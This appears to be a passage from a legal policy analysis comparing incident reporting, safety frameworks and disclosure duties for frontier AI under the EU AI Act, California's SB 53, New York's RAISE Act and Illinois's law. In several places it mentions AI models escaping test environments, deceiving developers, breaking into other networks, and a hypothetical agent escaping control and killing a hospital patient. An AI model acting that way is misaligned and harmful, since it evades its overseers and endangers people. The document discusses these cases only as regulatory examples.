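The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of the model's role, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know something, it must say so in the report. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, including an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. California's form doesn't require the cause or the company's response.

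Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model broke into another firm's servers. Its initial report is due by 6 March. If it reports on 6 March and is still working on the problem, it must send updates by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's list, and companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and suggests that the template should have had a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Companies must keep their records for at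 least five years.

### Breaches that hurt nobody

Under the Code, a company has five days to report the theft of a model's weights or an attack by its model on another company's network, even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 normally doesn't require companies to report either event. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet their threshold, but Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable in the EU.

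Herbosch also warns that future incidents may not legally count as "serious incidents". The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a company could argue that a breach doesn't qualify unless it causes serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report about a later security incident known as "RubyGems". The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company.

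In California, a model's deception of its developer can be reportable before any harm follows, which makes the state's trigger wider than the Code's in this one case. The Code sets no deadline for reporting deception that hasn't caused harm. A near miss may still oblige the provider to update its Model Report, so the AI Office could learn of the deception later through that update.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts consider the Act inapplicable to the recent escapes because it generally exempts research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules do not apply during the test but do apply once the model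 leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports the official's reading because it covers risks from a model's "development". But the exemption would mean little if it ended whenever a test went wrong. A court may have to decide between the two readings.

### Article 73 and the Omnibus

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices. The Commission's draft guidance (2025) does not cover the Article 55 duty. If a diagnostic tool built on a general-purpose model injured a patient, the tool's maker could have to report the incident under Article 73, and the model's provider could have to report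 it under Article 55. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, advises companies subject to both duties to align their reporting where possible.

The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act in 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but apparently did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Help Net Security reports that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content. The European Commission's summary of its original proposal lists no change to what providers of general-purpose models must document or report, but it includes a plan for the AI Office to supervise AI systems built on such models.

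### What signing the Code gives a company

Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission says reduces their administrative burden and gives them more legal certainty. However, the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Article 55 presumes compliance only for companies that meet European harmonised standards, so UGGC Avocats' *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication* overstates the Code's benefit by calling it a presumption of compliance.

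The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many are small, and the safety chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

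Article 55 requires a company that hasn't signed the Code to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" for assessment. If the company has a model with systemic risk, it must still evaluate the model, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The Code's fixed deadlines don't bind it, but if it took a month to report a cyberattack, it would have to explain why this was not undue delay. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the AI Office expects non-signatories to comply with the Code's three chapters another way. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he has seen the AI Office's approach directly. If he is right, the Code is in practice the standard even for companies that rejected it.

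### Enforcement and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective steps and impose fines. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists model recalls among the possible measures. The Commission first used its new powers later in August 2026 to request information from providers.

Article 101 limits fines to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Article 101 also allows fines for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. At the time of Hardwareluxx's report on the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission had not found an infringement by either company or imposed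 a penalty.

### Too heavy for companies, or too closed to the public?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company refused to sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about incident reporting, since the five-day rule covers breaches that the Act's definition doesn't mention. His objection is less convincing for the rest of the safety chapter, because Article 55 already requires Meta to carry out evaluation, mitigation and security for any model with systemic risk, whether or not it signs. The Code also limits the paperwork. Providers can refer to information they have already submitted, cover closely related models in a single report and avoid repeating assessments that are still valid. Smaller companies can give less detail.

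The opposite objection is that the Code asks for excellent documents but lets companies keep most of them from the public. Without these documents, researchers cannot check the companies' tests, and customers cannot avoid a provider whose justification for releasing a model is weak. Defenders can reply that companies will be franker with a regulator that must protect their secrets under Article 78, and that publishing full test results might help attackers. That reply is reasonable for the details of a dangerous capability, but it depends on officials being able to do the checking that the public cannot.

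Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture, she said, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

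Three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders that month. According to the summary in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a provider used and how its models performed in tests.

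## New York, Illinois and the attempt to align the rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which began as SB 315, copy the definitions and most of the wording of California's earlier law. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, so a developer that sells its models nationwide will then have to comply with the laws of three states as well as the EU's. The two laws set a shorter reporting deadline than California's and charge developers for the cost of supervision. New York's also lets an agency write further rules.

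### How New York moved toward California

New York's legislature first passed a different law from the one that will take effect. According to LawAI, the earlier bill required laboratories that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and put "appropriate" safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed a separate amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

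The amendment repealed and replaced the earlier text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it brought in California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former level. The final text omits the general duty to have appropriate safeguards, which was the strongest part of the bill. Like California, New York now requires large developers to follow a policy they write themselves. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call the alignment a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's lead. But New York also widened its definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

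### What the RAISE Act adds

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which it defines by the same four descriptions as California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. If its staff learn the facts on a Friday evening, the report is due by Monday evening, while California would allow 15 days.

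Officials get an earlier warning this way, but a company may know little about the cause after three days. As in California, it doesn't have to amend its report once it learns more.

New York has a way to fix this that California lacks. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The Act lets the office adopt rules, including new reporting or publication requirements, and gives information after an incident as an example. The office could therefore require a follow-up report on causes without new legislation. It might also be able to require reports of near misses that fit none of the four descriptions, although a developer could argue in court that this rewrites the legislature's definition.

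Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the company lists only owners of 50% or more. The statements will therefore reveal much more about investors in private laboratories than in listed technology groups. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, but the Act does not require it to publish who owns them.

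The statement resembles a licence, since a large developer cannot lawfully operate in New York without one. But the Act does not authorize the office to refuse a complete statement on the grounds that the company's safety work is poor.

Large developers share the cost of administering the Act. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the state's budget for this at $10.4 million. If eight companies split that sum equally, each would pay $1.3 million. The Act sets the shares "pro rata" but doesn't specify whether they depend on revenue, number of models or something else.

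The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office can separately impose $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus any unpaid fees. A full year without a statement would add $365,000, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so the Attorney General's penalties matter more.

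New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the ten framework topics, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" them. Morrison Foerster calls the two requirements identical, but a court could decide that a vague framework satisfies California's and not New York's. A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the New York office's agreement, while in California it only has to tell Cal OES. RAISE is less strict in other respects, as it has no whistleblower protections and exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities.

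### New York's preparations

Hochul announced on 21 September 2026 that the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) had hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that financial-services staff who know technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already preparing for the law, and that more full-time staff would join the office in the following months.

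DIGIT opened its registration portal in November, and large developers must register by 1 January. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department has issued guidance with quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. These late-November accounts mention no formal regulation that adds to the statute's duties. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that doesn't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

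The state also launched a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. If it does this well, New York will have technical staff outside the companies who can tell a serious framework from a vague one, which California's law does not provide. But the RAISE Act doesn't give the centre a right to test unreleased models, so its access to them may depend on the developers' cooperation.

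### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes it as modeled on the California and New York laws. The Illinois law takes its ownership statements, developer fees and penalties from New York, while its employee protections more closely resemble California's.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that one has occurred. They must report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security as well as the state's Attorney General. The Attorney General, who can sue, therefore does not have to wait for the emergency agency to pass the report on.

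Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts a year later. So do annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires. During 2027, large developers must still report incidents, file ownership statements and publish transparency reports. The transparency reports must summarize risk assessments made under a safety framework, even though Illinois does not yet require one. This should cause little trouble for developers that already have a framework under California's law.

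Illinois makes companies renew their ownership statements every year rather than every two years. It also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that researchers can compare models by computer. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report dangers to the state without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on any investigation. The Act contains no general rulemaking power like New York's, so Illinois will probably need new legislation to widen the reporting duties.

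### An example: one death and four jurisdictions

Suppose a large developer sells an AI agent that runs on a frontier model. One customer's agent escapes the customer's control, breaks into a Lyon hospital's network and switches off equipment, and a patient dies. The developer learns all this at noon on day 0.

The loss of control caused a death, so this is a critical safety incident in all three states. Their definitions don't restrict where the harm occurs, and New York's Act applies because the same model also operates in New York. The table assumes that the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

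| Recipient | Deadline | Required contents |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable authority, such as the police (all three states) | Noon on day 1, but only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not specified |
| New York: DIGIT | Noon on day 3 | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| Illinois: the emergency agency and the Attorney General | Noon on day 3 | The same four items |
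| EU: AI Office | Day 5 for the cyberattack, day 10 for the death | Harm and victims, chain of events, model, evidence of its role, the company's response and recommended action; updates every four weeks and a final report with the root cause |
| California: Cal OES | Day 15 | The same four items as New York |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same four items for Illinois's reporting form, so a developer can write one short report and send it to all three states. California's longer deadline saves the developer almost no work once it has written the report for New York. But it could lawfully wait another 12 days to inform Cal OES, even if it were based in San Francisco.

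The order changes if the developer learns of the break-in on day 0 but of the death only on day 6. The Code still requires a report on the cyberattack by day 5. The three states' deadlines start on day 6, so the developer must report to New York and Illinois by day 9 and to California by day 21. If the patient had survived unharmed, the break-in alone would not have started any state deadline.

A developer that reported this incident to none of the states would face at most $3 million in total fines, if it was the developer's first violation in each state and each state counted the failure to report as one violation. The EU's maximum fine would be at least €15 million, and much higher for a company with billions in turnover.

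### Shared definitions, shared gaps

The three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and they define catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents in almost the same words. A company can therefore decide once whether it is a large frontier developer and whether an event is reportable. AEI treats the laws as a group whose main parts are transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

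The shared wording also means that if one state's definition excludes an event, the others do too. For example, a theft of weights that injures nobody normally goes unreported in all three states. Three different definitions would have cost companies more, but one might have covered an event that another excluded.

The alignment may not last. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, and New York's office can add reporting duties by rule. Governor Newsom has proposed cutting California's deadline, currently the longest of the three, to 48 hours, which would make it the shortest. Developers would then write their reports for California first.

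CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study that runs to June 2026, compares nine approaches, including state bills, the EU's Code and voluntary commitments. It finds four measures in all nine: a safety framework, publication of that framework in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The EU's Code differs mainly in its broader scope.

### One document for the states and the AI Office

A developer can probably write a single safety framework for all four jurisdictions, but it would need two versions. The full version would cover the states' ten topics and follow the EU's more demanding list, which includes measurable risk tiers and a forecast of when the company will reach the next tier. The developer would send this version unredacted to the AI Office and publish another with the redactions that state law allows. It would have to describe and justify those redactions and keep the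 full text for five years.

Combining the documents could make a promise to the AI Office enforceable in New York, because state law penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. The state laws define a framework as a set of measures against catastrophic risk, so EU promises about, say, large-scale manipulation of the public may fall outside it. But a promise to test for biological weapons risks every six months would almost certainly count. A cautious lawyer might put the EU commitments in an annex and state that it isn't part of the company's state framework.

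Incident reports are easier to combine. An EU report includes most of what the states require, and the developer would need to add why the event is a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use. The states would then receive more than they require, unless the developer removed the extra information. The EU's detailed Model Report can't also serve as a state transparency report, because the states require transparency reports to be published and the Model Report contains test details that the developer may want only the AI Office to see.

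### How a federal rule could replace the state reports

All three laws contain an equivalence clause, which lets developers comply with a federal rule instead of the matching state duty. In New York this works as follows:

1. The office adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its incident-reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
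2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal rule.
3. The developer then counts as complying with New York's incident-reporting duty as long as it complies with the federal one. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates the RAISE Act.
4. Whenever it sends a report to federal authorities, it sends New York a copy at the same time.

The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions. California's clause also covers only incident reporting. Both states would still require safety frameworks and transparency reports, and New York would still require ownership statements and fees, so even a federal rule that met every condition would reduce duplication only in incident reporting.

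Illinois's clause goes further, because a developer that follows a designated federal rule counts as complying with the whole Act. The rule must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, the same definition of an incident and no audits could qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois. With a ten-day deadline, it would be stricter than California's rule but probably too weak for New York. With audits as well as the 72-hour deadline, it could satisfy all three states.

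The Illinois clause has two weaknesses. It doesn't require developers to send the state copies of their federal reports, so Illinois officials could stop hearing about incidents directly. Its conditions also don't mention whistleblowers or ownership statements, so a developer might argue that a federal rule that covers neither still excuses it from those duties. The state could reply that under the Act a developer counts as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

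Compliance with the EU's Code does not count under any of these clauses, since they recognize only federal documents.

### Federal law at the end of 2026

Congress has tried to stop state AI laws without first passing a general AI law of its own. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state laws by 99 votes to 1 in the summer of 2025, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and explored withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). An executive order can't repeal state statutes, so the task force would have to persuade a judge to block them.

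The administration became more concerned about the most capable models after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. CSIS reports that the White House briefly explored a government review of such models before release. Its June order set up only a voluntary programme for giving the government early access. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in the same week OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft Great American AI Act.

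On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord may make audits more common, but no court can penalize a company for ignoring it. As these accounts describe them, neither the June programme nor the accord requires incident reporting, so neither appears to meet the conditions in the states' equivalence clauses.

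Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and Trahan was still reworking her FRONTIER Act in November. The New York and Illinois laws are therefore still due to take effect on 1 January. A later federal law could override them, as well as California's.

### One standard or several

Frontier developers face three closely matched state laws. The extra cost of complying with all three comes from registration, fees, audits and different deadlines, and companies of this size can afford it. Supporters of a single federal standard often argue that state rules burden companies. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, cited 1,200 state bills as a sign that 50 states were going in 50 directions. Most bills never pass, so counting them is a poor measure of the burden. Commonplace cites an Institute for Family Studies survey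 that counted 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, only 33 of which regulated how private businesses develop or use AI.

National security is a better argument for a federal role. Kevin Frazier contends in the Yale Journal on Regulation that threats from frontier models are among the crises the Constitution's framers gave the federal government powers to handle. Federal agencies can use classified intelligence and respond across state borders, whereas one state's emergency office may struggle to judge whether a model helps build a weapon. This supports having a federal body that receives reports and tests models, but not cancelling state reports before that body exists.

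Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* proposes that a weak federal law should not override any state law on frontier AI, and that a strong one should override state law only on the functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or accrediting evaluators. Companies would get less certainty than from a complete ban on state rules, because they would have to work out where the federal function ends.

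Under an approach sometimes called "reverse federalism", states pass compatible laws first and Congress later adopts their common core. CSIS thinks this could speed up federal legislation, and the equivalence clauses prepare for it by allowing a matching federal reporting duty to replace the state ones. However, CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while the laws that passed mirrored existing industry practice. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both California's and New York's bills. The weakness of this approach is that a federal law based on the common core would also omit that requirement and would adopt the states' narrow definition of an incident.

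Others want states to keep experimenting. Defending the earlier New York bill, LawAI argued that defeating such a state law would probably lead to worse law or none, rather than a better federal one. With its audits, Illinois restored a measure that earlier states had dropped. States have also reacted quickly. CSIS wrote that emergency shutdown requirements had lost support and that none of the newer bills in four states contained one. By September, Hochul was considering such a requirement, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), and Newsom proposed one in November.

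But states will learn less from these experiments than they would in, say, education policy. The same few companies sell the same models everywhere and will usually run one safety programme that meets the strictest rule, so nobody can compare safety in New York with safety in Illinois. Frazier (2025) sets out a framework for state policy experiments but also warns of their risks, and cites concern that the United States could fall behind China. States can still compare how well the rules work in practice, such as whether a report written after three days has too little detail to be useful, or whether auditors find problems that officials missed. Even this will take time, because New York's first annual report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's a year later.

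The case for a single rule is therefore strongest for the reporting form and deadline, where differences between states add work and regulators learn little from them, and weakest for audits and rulemaking, where no state yet knows what works. States could gain part of the benefit of a single rule before Congress acts. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. In the Lyon example, Cal OES could then read the developer's report on day 3 instead of day 15.

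## Reports published when a model is released

The report published with a new model, often as part of a system card, is the easiest for outsiders to read of all the documents these laws require. The text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports. The legal minimum is low for a company that already writes long system cards. Anthropic's 2026 cards contain much more than that minimum, but readers can check only some of it.

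### What Anthropic's cards contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, covers the central items that a large developer must summarize. Anthropic tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, whether it could automate AI research, and whether it might seriously act against its developer's intentions. The company concluded that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. California's list of catastrophic risks does not include automated AI research as a separate entry, so testing for it apparently goes beyond what the law requires.

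Anthropic also assessed a later model by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, starts from Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall and found no new concerning alignment properties in it. SB 53 permits this kind of comparison, which saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to that of Opus 5. A model that is no more capable overall could also be better at one dangerous task, so readers need the separate results as well as the overall judgment.

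Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the two products are a single model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its additional safeguards stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards also make it hard for outsiders to repeat the company's tests, because a researcher who puts a dangerous question to Fable 5.1 mostly learns how well the safeguards work, not what the model could do without them.

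Ordinary test scores are easier to check if the company gives the right settings. On 3 June, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.8 card by replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in one test's description. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a model that is allowed more of them can often do better. Anyone who had repeated the test using the first version of the card would have used the wrong setting.

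Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a longer list of corrections. The company changed one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain level of capability to one about "all future frontier models", explaining that this was the wording of the original promise. Few readers would have noticed these changes without the dated list, which SB 53 does not require.

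Readers can challenge a card's reasoning as well as its numbers. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi compared the May card with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on severe risks. By his account, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons previously covered a model that could significantly help threat actors. It now covers only a model that can substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this change a clarification in the card and a revision in the policy. Thezvi considers it a weakening because a model must be more capable to reach the new threshold.

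Anyone with the two documents can check his point about the labels. The choice of label could matter legally, because SB 53 requires a justification for material changes but not for clarifications. It is harder to settle, from anything a developer publishes, his other objection that a shortage of top experts may not be the only thing holding attackers back.

These cards come from a company that endorsed SB 53, so they are probably a favourable sample. They are a poor guide to how much a reluctant company would publish.

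### Whether practice changed in January 2026

Voluntary disclosure seems to have been getting worse before SB 53 took effect. CalMatters reported around the turn of the year that the average score in Stanford's transparency index had fallen over the previous year, and that only three of the 13 companies regularly produced incident reports. The earlier index covered 14 companies, so some of the fall may be due to a change in the companies scored. Even so, the scores are not evidence that competition alone was making companies more open.

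A rise in scores in 2026 would not prove that SB 53 caused it. The EU's duties for new models began in August 2025, only five months before California's, and the Hugging Face breach then gave every developer a reason to reassure its customers. There is also no comparable group of developers exempt from the law. A better test would compare the items within each report. If companies became more open about the matters SB 53 lists, but not about those it omits, the law would be a more likely cause. Researchers would still have to judge quality, because a company can include every required heading and write little of value under it.

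A small piece of evidence comes from AB 2013, another California law that took effect on the same day, which makes developers of generative AI systems publish a summary of their training data. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a group that supports the law, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries. Elon Musk's company xAI sued instead. The mandate therefore probably produced some documents that would not otherwise exist, though their use is limited. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok model trained on a particular drawing may find a dataset's source and collection period, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

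### Release dates or regular dates

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 February, starts using it for its own research that day and releases it on 1 August. SB 53 does not require the public report until 1 August. Cal OES should have received a confidential summary of any internal-use assessment in the meantime, but the public would have had no report for six months. During that time the model could have helped write the company's software, and someone could have stolen it.

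The deadline may also affect the quality of the testing. A company can't lawfully release a model until it publishes the report, so each extra week of tests delays sales by a week. SB 53 sets no minimum period for testing, so a company in a hurry can run fewer tests and summarize those. Anthropic's February release is a mild example of this pressure. The company had published the Opus 4.6 card by 6 February, when it made the first corrections, but its separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model came out on 10 February. Readers of the first version therefore did not have the full analysis, though a gap of a few days doesn't show that Anthropic rushed its tests.

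A legislature could instead require public reports at regular intervals, such as every three months, covering all the frontier models a company uses or sells. The public would then hear about internal models before release. Companies would also have less reason to rush their tests, since late results could go into the next report without delaying a product. Large developers in California already prepare summaries of internal-use risk on roughly this schedule, so much of the extra work would be writing a version fit for publication.

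The main reply is that people need information about a model when they start using it. If a company published its quarterly report on 1 April and released a new model on 2 April, customers would wait almost three months for the test results. Regular reports could also reveal unreleased products to competitors and show thieves which companies have something worth stealing. A release-day report also gives the company a reason to look at bad results while it can still hold the model back.

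The report should come with the release if the main worry is that customers will misuse a model, but regular reports are better if the main worry is that the model will escape or that someone will steal it before release. A state could combine the two by requiring basic facts and test results at release and a wider account of the company's risks every few months. The EU's Code already does something similar for officials, who receive a Model Report at release and later updates.

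### When a state may compel a company to publish

When a state orders a company to publish something, it is regulating the company's speech, so the company can challenge the order under the First Amendment. The result depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes them as follows.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
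|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without being more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For some compelled commercial disclosures | A "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosure, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

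Courts uphold most disclosure laws under *Zauderer* but rarely uphold a law under strict scrutiny. Judges disagree about which disclosure laws *Zauderer* covers. The case concerned misleading advertising, and a minority of judges would apply its test only to laws against deception. Others apply it to factual disclosures that serve many purposes, including health warnings and labels that show where meat comes from.

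Courts also disagree about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law requiring notices in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's warning about mobile-phone radiation. But courts have since struck down cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

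A developer could cite the chemical-warning cases to challenge SB 53, since experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. But the chemical laws required businesses to give a warning, while SB 53 lets a company report that the risk is very low, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

### X Corp. v. Bonta

The Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* is a more serious obstacle. California's AB 587 required social media companies to report twice a year on how their terms of service defined and dealt with hate speech, disinformation, extremism and similar categories. The court held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment. In the extracts printed by The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, the judges reasoned in three steps:

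1. The reports would make a company restate its practices in the state's language and reveal its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".
2. Such views are not commercial speech, even if customers would like to know them. Otherwise a state could make a company publish its managers' political affiliations.
3. Strict scrutiny therefore applies, and the law fails because California could have asked for less, such as whether a company moderates a category at all.

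The state didn't argue that AB 587 could survive strict scrutiny. The appeal also left alone a separate duty to post terms of service.

In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, law professor Eric Goldman agrees with the result but finds the court's reasoning weak. He points out that any disclosure can influence customers, so the line between commercial and other speech is easy to dispute. He thinks the court should have relied on how such reports push publishers to change their editorial decisions. That reasoning would leave SB 53 safer, because a developer that reports the results of a weapons test is not explaining how it edits other people's speech. The court's actual reasoning is broader and covers any report that makes a company give opinions on a contested subject.

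### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI's suit against California's AB 2013 is the current legal test for AI disclosure. The law requires developers to disclose facts such as the sources and approximate size of their training datasets, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information. In December 2025, xAI argued that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

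Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. He seemed inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he doubted that *Zauderer* extended so far beyond misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson* instead. He said it was too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary, and warned that xAI might still win. xAI had offered only generalities to support its trade secret claim. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that the summaries published by xAI's rivals make this claim harder to prove, because xAI would have to explain why its position is different.

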